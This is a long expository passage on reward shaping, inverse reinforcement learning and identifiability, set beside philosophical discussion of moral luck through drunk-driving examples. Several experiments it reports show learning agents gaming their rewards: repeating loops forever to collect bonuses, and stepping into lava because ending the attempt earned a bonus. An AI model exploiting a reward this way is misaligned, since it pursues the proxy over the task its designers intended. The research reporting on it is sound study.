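Knox and colleagues (2023) examine what happens when people judge behaviour by regret but designers assume those judgments are based on summed rewards. The trained program learns an estimate of the advantage and uses it as a reward. If the estimate is perfect, this amounts to shaping with V* and leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but errors may put the score of the best act in a state slightly above or below 0. True advantages are never positive, so their sum around a loop can't exceed 0. If the estimated scores around a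 loop add up to even slightly more than 0, an agent that doesn't discount will repeat the loop forever.

They tested this in 90 small gridworlds, using artificial judges that followed the regret model. In each of 1,080 runs, they compared an agent that took the highest-scoring act at every step with one that treated the scores as rewards and maximised their sum. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the loops' totals predicted which would do better. When some loop had a positive total, the agent that summed scores avoided ending the task, which helped it only if the task was best left unfinished. When every loop had a negative total, it hurried to the end.

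Subtracting each state's highest score from all the scores in that state removes the problem, and the two agents then performed equally well in the 90 gridworlds. The researchers still advise against it, because the judges might have been summing rewards. In the guide's original table, the subtraction would give beginning a score of −1 and declining a score of 0, so the guide would stay at home. The researchers prefer to include fragments that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 from then on. In 30 gridworlds, this brought the highest scores closer to 0, though not all the way.

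The paper applies the same analysis to the training of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their developers learned a score from people's comparisons of responses, then trained the model to maximise the score of each response by itself, as if γ were 0. Ignoring the rest of the conversation in this way is unjustified if the score is a reward, but correct if it is an advantage, because an advantage already accounts for what can follow. Knox and colleagues consider the advantage interpretation more consistent, but acknowledge that regret does not describe all human preferences.

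## Charging for harm or for risk when circumstances change

A principle that penalises an act can lead to the same choices as one that penalises its results, as long as the act's chance of causing those results stays the same. If that chance changes, the two principles may lead to different choices.

### A drunk driver and a taxi

Suppose a woman has had too much to drink at a party and can drive home or take a taxi. Taking the taxi is worth 0. Driving is worth 5, because it is cheaper and quicker, but it causes a crash with probability 0.01. The harm principle charges 1,000 for a crash and nothing for driving drunk. The risk principle charges 10 for every drunk drive and nothing more for a crash.

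| What happens | Harm principle | Risk principle |
|---|---|---|
| She drives and arrives safely | 5 | −5 |
| She drives and crashes | −995 | −5 |
| Average for driving | −5 | −5 |
| She takes the taxi | 0 | 0 |

Driving is worth 5 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −5 under the harm principle and 5 − 10 = −5 under the risk principle. She should take the taxi under both principles, and driving is worse than the taxi by the same amount in each case.

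The two tables differ by redistribution over results, since they divide the same average differently between safe drives and crashes. Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions give every act the same Q-value in a given environment if and only if they differ in this way. So while the roads stay as they are, the harm principle and the risk principle evaluate acts, policies and situations identically. They differ only in how they score drives that have already happened: a drive that ended in a crash scores 1,000 less than a safe one under the harm principle, but the same as a safe one under the risk principle.

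### Whether the unlucky driver is more to blame

Suppose two friends leave a party equally drunk and drive home equally badly, but a child runs in front of one of them and is hit. Neither driver controlled where the child was, but many people would put more blame on the one who hit her. *The Problem of Moral Luck* gives a similar case from Thomas Nagel. Nagel and Bernard Williams made the problem famous in the 1970s with two papers, both called "Moral Luck". Nagel applied the term to cases where we judge someone for what they do even though an important part of it depends on factors beyond their control. Philosophers call luck in how things turn out resultant luck.

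The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) explains how such judgments conflict with the Control Principle, which says that we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. The principle implies that the two friends are equally to blame. Kant similarly wrote that a good will that achieves nothing would still shine like a jewel.

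People who accept the Control Principle have to explain why the friends seem different. One explanation is that we rarely know how recklessly someone drove, and a crash is some evidence that she drove worse than a driver who got home. Experiments by Kneer and Machery support this. When participants compared two scenarios that differed only in their outcome, they tended to judge the agents equally blameworthy. Participants who saw only one scenario blamed the agent more if the outcome was harmful, almost entirely because they believed the agent had been more negligent. They seem to have inferred from the harm that the risk was greater.

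A second explanation is that we expect the two friends to feel differently, and mistake this for a difference in blame. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which differs from a bystander's regret and may include a wish to make amends. Susan Wolf thinks it is a virtue to take responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, even beyond what one is to blame for.

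Michael Moore accepts moral luck. He argues that if the driver who hit the child should blame herself more, we have no good reason left to deny that she is more blameworthy. He thinks the best explanation for why we feel more guilt and resentment when harm results is that the person deserves more blame.

Matt Talbert has recently argued for the opposite view with two examples in which two assassins shoot the same victim. In the first, either shot alone would have killed him, and in the second, both were necessary. Theories of causation disagree about whether each assassin contributed more to the death in the first case or the second. Talbert finds it implausible that we have to settle this disagreement to know how blameworthy the assassins are. If he is right, people's contribution to an outcome does not affect how blameworthy they are, and it is hard to see how the outcome itself could.

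Michael Zimmerman's position fits the two tables well. He holds that the driver who hit the child is responsible for more things than her friend is, but that both are responsible to the same degree. The harm principle's table records what each driver caused, and the risk principle's table what each risked.

Someone can accept the harm principle without accepting moral luck. Suppose a sober driver has a 0.0001 chance of a crash. Driving is worth 5 − 0.1 = 4.9, so she does the right thing by driving. If a child runs out in front of her and she crashes, her drive scores −995, the same as the drunk driver's. Few people would blame her, so the scores in the table cannot also measure blame. Someone can use the harm principle to decide what to do, regard every crash as a disaster, and still hold that the two friends are equally to blame.

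The law does not consistently follow the Control Principle. In the United States, murder carries a heavier penalty than attempted murder, although the Model Penal Code recommends the same penalty for some attempts as for the completed crimes. Several philosophers argue that there can be good legal reasons for the difference, such as balancing deterrence against privacy, even if the two criminals are equally blameworthy.

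### Safer roads

Suppose better street lighting and a car that brakes by itself reduce the chance of a crash from 0.01 to 0.001. Under the harm principle, driving is now worth 5 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 4, so the woman should drive, since the taxi is still worth 0. Under the risk principle, driving is still worth −5, so it is wrong. The two principles disagree whenever the chance of a crash is below 0.005.

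A fixed charge can also be the more lenient of the two. Suppose no taxis are running, and the only alternative to driving is a night on the host's floor, worth −8. On ordinary roads, she should drive under both principles, since −5 is better than −8. If ice raises the chance of a crash to 0.1, driving is worth −95 under the harm principle, so she should sleep on the floor. Under the risk principle, the charge is still 10 and driving is still worth −5, so she should drive on the ice.

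A third principle charges each drunk drive for its expected harm, which is 1,000 times the chance of a crash. The charge is 10 at a chance of 0.01, 1 at 0.001 and 100 on the ice. The best action on any road is the same under this principle as under the harm principle, and the two friends still get the same score. So people who think blame depends only on risk can accept a principle that works in new circumstances. They go wrong only if they calculate the charge of 10 once and keep it after the roads have changed, instead of applying the rule again.

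As with the guide's promise, a designer can write this rule as a reward function only by splitting the state, here into icy and dry roads. Such a reward function cannot cover conditions that nobody foresaw.

A fixed charge still has an advantage, because people who have been drinking are poor judges of how well they can drive. If the woman believes that the chance of a crash is 0.001 when it is really 0.01, both the harm principle and the expected-harm rule will lead her to drive, at a true value of −5. The fixed charge would have kept her off the road without requiring any estimate. Someone who defends the charge as a precaution should be willing to lower it if the roads become permanently safer, but someone who thinks drunk driving shows contempt for other people, whatever the odds, will keep it at 10.

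The expected-harm rule removes luck in results, but it leaves what Nagel called circumstantial luck. If two equally drunk people live in towns where the chances of a crash are 0.01 and 0.001, the rule charges the person in the first town ten times as much. Nagel's example is people who collaborated with the Nazis but might have led exemplary lives if their employers had moved them to Argentina in 1929.

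Zimmerman replies that we should judge people by what they would freely have done in other circumstances. If the driver in the safer town would also have driven on the dangerous roads, she is as blameworthy as the other driver. To judge her this way, we would have to know her policy in environments she has never been in. Nathan Hanna objects with the example of Jenny, who grew up in a peaceful utopia and never developed the traits that would help her resist tyranny. She would collaborate under a regime like the Nazis', but Hanna thinks she is less culpable than someone who actually did.

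### How much one environment leaves open

Infinitely many tables value driving at −5 when the chance of a crash is 0.01, including those of the harm principle and the risk principle. Another gives −105 for arriving safely and 9,895 for a crash. This table rewards crashes, but on ordinary roads it gives drunk driving the same negative value as the others do, because crashes are too rare to make up for the penalty on safe journeys. If the chance of a crash rose to 0.02, driving would be worth 0.98 × (−105) + 0.02 × 9,895 = 95, and the woman should drive according to this table.

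An observer who saw only what people did on ordinary roads could not rule this principle out. Skalse and colleagues show that the problem is general. If the probabilities of results change for some acts, redistribution under the old probabilities can always produce a reward function that gives each of those acts whatever average reward we choose under the new ones.

The proof needs only two equations for each act. In the driver's case, let *x* be the reward for arriving safely, *y* the reward for a crash, and L the number we choose for driving on the safer roads. Then

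0.99x + 0.01y = −5 and 0.999x + 0.001y = L.

These equations have a solution for every L because the two sets of probabilities differ. The solution is the harm principle when L is 4, the risk principle when L is −5, and the principle that favors crashes when L is −95.

The result applies to anything an observer can calculate from Q-values, including the full list of optimal acts and the behaviour of a noisy agent. A program that learned its reward function by watching drivers at a crash probability of 0.01 is therefore not guaranteed to do the right thing at 0.001. Skalse adds that even a tiny change in the probabilities of a single act's outcomes can make the rewards that fit the observed behaviour differ by the maximum STARC distance.

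This worst case requires extreme rewards when the change is small. The value of driving changes by the change in the probability of a crash times the difference between the rewards for a safe drive and a crash. If the probability falls only from 0.01 to 0.0099, driving becomes better than the taxi only if that difference is more than 50,000. An observer who knows the difference is at most 10,000 therefore knows that the value of driving has changed by no more than 1. So a limit on how bad a crash could reasonably be provides some of the guarantee that behaviour alone cannot.

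Redistribution is impossible if rewards depend only on the state and the action, because each action in a given state then has only one reward. To charge for a crash, we must add a "crashed" state and attach the charge to every action the driver can take there. An observer who watches her on only one kind of road may still be unable to work out the charge, because it is the same whatever she does in the crashed state.

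### A fixed table and a new discount factor

Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it keeps the same acts optimal under any transition probabilities. But the bonus depends on the discount factor, so a table of bonuses calculated for one discount factor can change which acts are optimal under another.

Suppose the guide's two-step task has a potential of −20 once the job has begun. With γ at 0.9, beginning earns 0.9 × (−20) = −18, finishing earns 10 + 20 = 30, and abandoning earns 2 + 20 = 22. Declining still earns 1. The next table shows what happens if we keep these rewards and lower γ to 0.5.

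| Plan | Original, γ = 0.9 | Shaped, γ = 0.9 | Original, γ = 0.5 | Shaped, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| begin and finish | 9 | 9 | 5 | −3 |
| begin and abandon | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1 | −7 |
| decline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When γ is 0.5, starting the job is still optimal under the original rewards, but declining it is optimal under the shaped rewards. The shaped rewards include a penalty for taking on a job and a bonus for finishing it. An agent that cares less about the future gives less weight to the bonus, while the penalty still counts in full.

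To see where the difference comes from, we can rewrite the bonus. If we calculated it with a discount factor γ₁ and now use γ₂, then

γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s').

The part in brackets is ordinary shaping for the new discount factor, so it is harmless. The rest is an extra reward for reaching *s'*. Here that extra reward is 0.4 × (−20) = −8, which lowers the value of beginning and finishing from 5 to −3. If we recalculate the bonus with γ at 0.5, beginning earns −10 instead of −18, and the plan is worth 5 again.

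Skalse proves that the problem affects every reward-learning method that cannot detect shaping, including methods based on any of the three standard models of behaviour. These methods cannot guarantee that a learned reward will have the right optimal policies under a different discount factor, unless the agent's actions make no difference to what happens next.

If discounting represents only the risk of interruption, we can set γ to 1 and instead give the job a 0.1 probability of ending without reward just after the guide sets out. With the same potential, setting out earns −20 if he reaches the second state and 0 if something stops him, so it averages −18. If the risk of interruption rises to one half, the average automatically becomes −10, and setting out and finishing is worth −10 + 0.5 × 30 = 5, which is the correct value. The fixed table fails because it keeps the old average of −18,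 just as the risk principle kept its charge of 10.

Redistribution over results, by contrast, preserves the optimal policies under any discount factor, but only if the probabilities of the results don't change, because it then leaves the average reward of every act unchanged.

| Fixed change to the rewards | Safe if the probabilities change? | Safe if the discount factor changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | yes | yes |
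| Constant shift in tasks that never end | yes | yes |
| Potential-based shaping | yes | not always |
| Redistribution over results | not always | yes |

### Watching the same person in different circumstances

An observer who can watch someone in more than one environment can rule out many of these rewards. Suppose the woman behaves like a noisy agent with β = 1, so that the observer can calculate the difference in value between driving and the taxi from the odds of her choices. If driving is worth 5 less than the taxi at a crash probability of 0.01 and 4 more at 0.001, the difference between the rewards for a safe drive and a crash must be 9/0.009 = 1,000, as the harm principle implies. If driving is worth 5 less at both probabilities, the difference must be zero, as the risk principle implies.

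Two discount factors can reveal a potential in the same way. Under the original rewards, beginning the job is worth 8 more than declining it when γ is 0.9 and 4 more when γ is 0.5. Only the reward for finishing is discounted, so it must be (8 − 4)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 10. Under the shaped rewards, the differences are 8 and −4, so the reward for finishing must be 30. The observer still cannot tell whether beginning and declining earn 0 and 1 or 100 and 101, because only their difference affects the choice.

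Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats this kind of observation as an experiment. The experimenter changes the layout of a maze and watches how the same agent behaves in each version. If the experimenter can choose any environment, a few are enough to remove all the uncertainty that experiments can remove. If the agent always acts optimally, no experiment can reveal the scale of its rewards.

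The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model that only describes their past behaviour will poorly predict the effects of a new policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) cite his critique in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* as a reason to look for the rewards people actually face, not just any rewards that fit their behaviour.

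Cao and colleagues study agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, with weight λ. Suppose we know how often such an agent takes each action in each state, written π(a|s). Cao and colleagues prove that for any function *v* that gives a number to each state, exactly one reward function produces that behaviour and has *v* as its value function:

reward for *a* in *s* = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v(s') over the results of *a*).

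So we cannot infer how valuable each state is to the agent from its behaviour in one environment. The formula resembles shaping, with *v* in place of −Φ, except that it uses the average value of the next state under the current probabilities. If the probabilities change, this average becomes out of date. That is why the penalty for being in the crashed state can stay hidden even if rewards do not depend on the next state.

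A second environment provides a second set of equations. Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents have the same rewards but different discount factors or transition probabilities, their behaviour identifies the rewards up to a constant, provided the environments differ enough. The precise condition is that no non-constant reward function can be explained by two different sets of state values, one for each environment, that both vary between states.

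If someone changes the assumed state values in one environment, no change to the state values in the other may alter the implied rewards in the same way, unless each change adds the same amount to every state's value.

In practice, the two environments should not be too similar. If the observer sees the drunk driver in environments with crash probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0099, an error of 0.1 in the estimated value of driving changes the inferred penalty for a crash by 1,000. Cao and colleagues give this warning in a more general form.

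One person with a deadline can provide enough variety. Her rewards stay the same as the remaining steps run down, so the future matters less to her choices as the deadline approaches. Cao and colleagues prove that these choices can also identify the rewards up to a constant. The observer must know what she gains at the deadline, she must be able to reach every state, and her actions must lead to sufficiently varied sequences of states.

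Other researchers tried to learn rewards from a single environment that would still work in new ones. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced AIRL, the imitation method whose agents tended to end episodes early, in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their experiments, agents could use the learned rewards even when the environment had changed significantly since training, and AIRL did much better than earlier methods. They called a reward disentangled if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of transition probabilities in a given collection, which means it passes the transfer test for those environments. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same definition. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines which training environments allow AIRL to learn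 such a reward when the true reward depends only on the state.

Later work made the conditions for transfer more precise. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions under which two or three experts reveal their shared reward up to a constant, including the case of two experts who differ only in their discount factors. These results assume the observer knows each expert's whole policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) drops this assumption and uses a limited number of demonstrations. It gives conditions under which a reward learned from two experts in sufficiently different environments transfers to any transition probabilities, while a reward learned from a single expert transfers only when the transition probabilities change slightly.

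Demonstrations are often hard to obtain, so it helps to choose the environments well. A robotics laboratory can easily change the weight of an object or the friction of a surface, but it needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that selects the environments in which to observe the expert. It first tries each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly selects the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

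Villin and colleagues measure success by how much of the expert's true reward an agent loses in the worst available environment by following the learned reward. They prove that, after the first phase, this loss shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds of observation, however many environments are available. In their experiments, the program needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions, with bounded weights. This excludes redistribution over results and the extreme rewards in Skalse's worst cases. The guarantee also assumes that the expert's noise level is known, though using the wrong level only adds an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best policy.

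### Agreement in one world and in every possible world

Philosophers often choose imaginary cases for the same reason that Villin and colleagues' program chooses environments. A question about drunk driving on a private track where nobody could get hurt separates the harm principle from the risk principle, since driving there is worth 5 under one and −5 under the other. The same question about an ordinary road cannot separate them. If people are bad at predicting what they would think or do, their answers are less reliable evidence than their conduct, but some of the most informative environments are imaginary.

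Two people can both condemn drunk driving for thirty years and then disagree once cars brake by themselves, because their agreement depended on a fact about cars as well as on their principles. Agreement in one world is much weaker than agreement in every possible world, which is what philosophers claim for deontically equivalent theories, but it can be enough for a practical purpose. A town that wants to ban drunk driving this year does not need to know which principle its residents hold. If the ban is meant to remain after today's cars are replaced, the town may need to know.

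The harm principle and the expected-harm rule agree about what to do in every world, so we could never tell from someone's conduct which one she holds. Under either, she will take the taxi on ordinary roads and drive on the safer ones. We would have to ask what she thinks of the two friends after one of them has hit the child. Even then, her answer would not show which one she holds if she uses the harm principle only to guide action and judges blame separately.

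## Agents that learn by trial and error

Designers add shaping bonuses for agents that still have to find the best policy. The shaping theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the best whatever potential the designer chooses, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will find that policy quickly or avoid doing harm while it learns. The choice of potential can affect both.

### Lava between the agent and its goal

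Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured these effects in 160 training runs on two small grids, where an agent has to get from one corner to the opposite one. In one task, a line of lava with a single opening crosses the grid, and stepping into the lava ends the attempt with a reward of 0. In the other, a wall replaces the lava. Reaching the goal earns a reward between 0.1 and 1, depending on how quickly the agent gets there, and each attempt lasts at most 324 steps. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7×7 or 5×5 section of the grid. The layout changes with every attempt.

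The researchers registered their conditions, measures and statistical tests before the runs. Within each task and view they changed only the reward, and they trained ten agents on each version. Some agents received only the reward for reaching the goal. Others also received potential-based shaping, with a potential that rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. In one group, the potential was proportional to the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal. In another, it was proportional to the negative of the length of the shortest route around walls and lava. A further group received a bonus for every step that brought them closer in a straight line and no penalty for moving away, the same flaw that made the simulated bicycle ride in circles.

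The table gives the results for the lava task. Success is the share of test attempts that reached the goal, averaged over all of training. Early deaths are the share of attempts that ended in lava during the first sixth of training.

| Extra reward | Success, wide view | Success, narrow view | Early deaths, wide view | Early deaths, narrow view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 56% | 44% | 22.5% | 18.7% |
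| straight-line potential | 45% | 45% | 53.3% | 58.2% |
| shortest-route potential | 84% | 79% | 28.9% | 43.0% |
| bonus for approaching only | 0% | not tested | 7.7% | not tested |

Agents without a bonus had trouble finding the opening. In five runs that the researchers examined, deaths were common only at first. Most later failures were attempts that ran out of time, and in 88 per cent of those the agent never got past the lava. The shortest-route potential rises along the path through the opening, and agents that received it learned faster with both views. The straight-line potential made no detectable difference to success. In the wall task, agents without a bonus already succeeded nearly every time, so shaping could not help much. The straight-line potential slowed learning there when agents had the narrow view.

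None of the 20 agents with the bonus for approaching learned either task. An agent can step forward, turn round, step back and turn round again in six actions. Repeating this forever earns up to about 2.0 in discounted bonuses, roughly as much as going to the goal earns in reward and bonuses together. These agents also died least often, presumably because going back and forth kept most of them out of the lava.

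The straight-line potential more than doubled early deaths with both views, and the shortest-route potential did so with the narrow view. This happened because terminal states must have a potential of zero and every other potential in this experiment was negative, so any step that ended the attempt raised the potential and earned a bonus. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5, so stepping into lava earns 0.5 at once, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12.

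Over a whole attempt, the lava has no such advantage, because every path from halfway to the goal also earns bonuses with a discounted total of 0.5, plus the reward for reaching the goal. The optimal policy therefore avoids the lava. But an agent at the start of training has rarely reached the goal, so it has much more experience of the immediate reward than of the later ones.

Lowering the potential of the squares next to the lava did not help. Khabibullaev and Dandekar lowered it by about 0.12 in ten runs, and 56.3 per cent of early attempts still ended in death. An agent loses about 0.12 when it enters such a square, but it gets the same amount back if it then steps into the lava.

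Raising every nonterminal potential by 1 would turn the bonus for the fatal step into a penalty, but it would also penalize the agent for reaching the goal. The researchers tried this only in the wall task, where three of the ten agents with the narrow view and the shortest-route potential had gone in loops and never learned. A negative potential gives a small bonus even for standing still, and in the failed runs an attempt that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. Raising the potentials turned this small bonus into a small penalty, but two of ten agents still never learned, and the cause remains unknown.

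A human apprentice could make the same mistake as the agents in the lava. If having begun the guide's job has a potential of −20, abandoning the walker earns 22 and finishing earns 30, so abandoning her is still the worse choice. But an apprentice who had only abandoned walkers, and had felt great relief each time, would have some reason to do it again.

The experiment is small. It used two grids and one learning algorithm with one set of settings, and the comparison of deaths was not among the registered tests. With the wide view, the gain from the shortest-route potential over no bonus only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.0499), although it was much clearer with the narrow view (p = 0.007). The researchers also calculated the potentials from a full map that the agents could not see. The shortest-route bonus therefore gave agents information about where the opening was, and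 the experiment cannot separate the value of that information from the value of more frequent rewards. Still, it is good evidence that rewards with the same optimal policies can produce very different learners. (The time limit makes the match slightly inexact, but by no more than a few hundredths of a point.)

### Shaping as a first guess

A 2003 result about Q-learning makes these effects easier to understand. In Q-learning, the agent keeps a table of estimates of the Q-function. After each step, it adds the reward it received to the discounted highest estimate for the next state, then moves its estimate for the action it took part of the way towards that sum.

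Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two agents that learn by trial and error. The first receives potential-based shaping. The second receives no shaping, but each of its estimates starts higher than the first agent's by the potential of the state. Wiewiora proved that if the two agents have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amounts.

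For example, suppose the potential in the two-step task is 5 once the job has begun, and γ is 0.9. The first agent starts with all its estimates at 0, and both agents move their estimates halfway at each step. Each agent begins and finishes the job once.

| Agent | Beginning | Finishing | Abandoning (not tried) |
|---|---|---|---|
| with shaping | 0 → 2.25 | 0 → 2.5 | 0 |
| with higher first estimates | 0 → 2.25 | 5 → 7.5 | 5 |

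When the first agent begins the job, it receives a bonus of 4.5. The second receives nothing, but it reaches a state that it already values at 5, which is worth 4.5 after discounting. When they finish, the first agent receives 10 − 5 = 5, while the second receives 10 and compares it with an estimate of 5. Both agents make the same correction, and both then value finishing 2.5 higher than abandoning.

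Nearly all methods of choosing an action depend only on the differences between estimates in the same state. Two examples are always taking the action with the highest estimate and the Boltzmann model of noisy choice. With any such method, the two agents have the same chance of taking each action at every point in their training.

For an agent that learns by trial and error, the potential works like a prior belief about how good each situation is. Experience can correct a bad belief, but this may take a long time. Wiewiora warns that in tasks with a distant goal, if the agent's estimates start too low, the time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the estimates start too high and the results of actions are certain, the time grows only polynomially. High estimates help because trying an action lowers its estimate, so the agent moves on to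 actions it has not tried.

The deaths in the lava fit this account, although the equivalence is only approximate for Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents, which used neural networks and a different algorithm. A potential of −0.5 halfway to the goal corresponds to an initial estimate that being there is worth −0.5, while ending the attempt is worth 0. To an agent that starts with this estimate, ending the attempt at once looks better than continuing.

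Wiewiora's result also affects how we should understand the moral view behind the potential of 5, that a guide deserves credit for setting out and then owes the walker something. Suppose one apprentice learns this view, and another learns the plain welfare principle but expects from the outset that being on the mountain with a walker will be worth 5. If both learn by Q-learning, nobody could tell them apart by their conduct at any stage. The first apprentice's apparent extra moral commitment has the same effect on learning as the second's expectation about results.

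Designers can avoid guessing a potential by using the agent's own current value estimates. Adamczyk and colleagues tried this on 40 Atari video games and found that it sped up learning overall. It worked best when the potential was about twice the estimate, but their proof that the method converges covers only multiples below about 0.005 when γ is 0.99. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews twelve families of methods whose guidance changes during training, and considers it unresolved how the speed of those changes relates to the learner's stability.

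### Language-model agents and a looser use of potentials

Researchers now use potentials to train agents in which a language model chooses the actions, such as clicking on links to complete a task on a website. These tasks usually give a reward only at the end. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) train a second model to estimate how much of a task the agent has completed, and give the agent a bonus when the estimate rises. Their agent completed 43 per cent of the test tasks, compared with 35 per cent for the best rival method using the same language model. Their bonus leaves out the discount factor, and they retrain the second model as the agent learns. They acknowledge that practical methods of this kind relax the theorem's guarantee to make learning easier.

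In *PGPO*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) give each state a potential equal to the average result of the attempts that passed through it. A sensible step in a failed attempt can then get credit if it led to a state from which other attempts succeeded. They use the differences in potential to adjust training directly instead of adding them to the reward, and they do not claim that this preserves the optimal policies.

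Müller and Kudenko (2026) keep the exact form of the theorem for robot tasks in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. A small model picks the image closer to the goal from each pair it is shown, and a potential learned from these choices guides the robot. Because the potential is zero in terminal states, the model's mistakes can slow learning but do not change the optimal policies. Elsewhere the potential lies between 0 and 0.9. The reward for reaching the goal is 1, so the total reward for the final step is still positive after shaping subtracts the potential.

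### Several agents learning together

A single Q-learner that keeps trying every action will eventually correct a bad first guess, but a bad guess can have permanent effects when several agents learn together.

In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria of a game. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping lowers every return an agent can get from a given start by the same amount, so its best reply stays the same. They then used a two-agent game to show that shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach. The first agent chooses between a safe option worth 9 and a risky one. If it takes the risk, each agent picks one of two actions, and the result is worth 10 if they pick the same action and −10 otherwise. Taking the safe option is an equilibrium, and so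 is taking the risk and agreeing on either action.

In 100 repetitions without shaping, the agents ended up coordinating 72 per cent of the time. With a potential that was highest after matching actions, they always ended up coordinating, and after 2,000 rounds they were more likely to coordinate than the unshaped agents ever became. With a potential that was highest after mismatched actions, they settled on the safe option and never coordinated. Mismatching was not an equilibrium with or without shaping, and the agents learned it only when the researchers replaced the potential with a plain bonus for reaching the mismatched state.

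The result requires each agent's potential to depend only on the state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) contrasts this with a reward that one agent gets when another does well. Its example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. If each player instead receives the sum of both rewards, each gets 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one defects, and 2 if both defect. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. Adding concern for others to the reward in this way therefore changes which arrangements are stable, whereas a potential can only help people reach an arrangement that was already stable without it.

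### What to teach and what is true

Moral philosophers have long distinguished what makes an act right from how people should decide what to do. Critics of utilitarianism complained that nobody could apply it. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that such objections fail because the critics do not clearly separate the two. A utilitarian can accept the theory's account of what makes acts right and recommend some other procedure for making decisions.

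In *Act utilitarianism*, Eggleston (2014) calls views like those of R. M. Hare and Peter Railton "indirect utilitarianism" because they distinguish a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. Hare thought that people should normally follow fairly simple principles and use utilitarian reasoning only to choose those principles and to resolve conflicts between them. Railton described someone who accepts that consequences determine what is right but cultivates habits and attachments that keep him from calculating all the time, because he acts better that way.

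In these examples, the procedure sometimes gives the wrong answer. Someone who follows the rule "never lie" will occasionally tell the truth when a lie would do more good. By contrast, shaping a principle with a potential never changes which acts are right under it, but can change how suitable the principle is for teaching.

Suppose a mountain school can choose between two manuals for apprentice guides. Both contain the welfare principle, but each adds a different potential. The first rewards apprentices for getting the walker closer to the valley in a straight line, and the second for getting her further along a safe path. Guides who have mastered the first manual will act exactly like those who have mastered the second. But apprentices who use the first manual lead more walkers over cliffs before they master it. Someone might conclude that the principles in the two manuals are morally different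 after all.

It seems right to reply that the two principles differ in the effects of teaching them, which has no bearing on whether they are true. An accurate account of how locks work may help burglars, but it is still accurate. The choice of manual further supports this reply, because teaching is itself an act. If we extend the task to include the school's choice, and the potentials still meet the theorem's conditions, both principles will recommend the same manual. A school that accepted the principle in the dangerous manual should therefore teach from the other one.

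Some moral views give the effects of teaching a larger role. John Rawls thought a conception of justice was better supported if people who grow up under it tend to acquire a desire to act on it. On a view like his, poor results from teaching a principle could be a reason to reject it, so the reply would need a separate defence. Rule consequentialists hold that an act is right if it is permitted by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences, and many of them count the costs of teaching those rules. Those who do would prefer the second manual. But both manuals permit the same acts, so this preference doesn't change what a guide ought to do.

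When several agents learn together, reward shaping can change which actions are best for an agent without changing its best response to any given behavior by the others. Devlin and Kudenko's agents learned to coordinate with one potential and to play safe with another. Under both shaped rewards, the first agent should take the safe option if the second has learned to mismatch, and take the risk if the second has learned to match. The first agent behaved differently under the two potentials because the second had learned different behavior under each.
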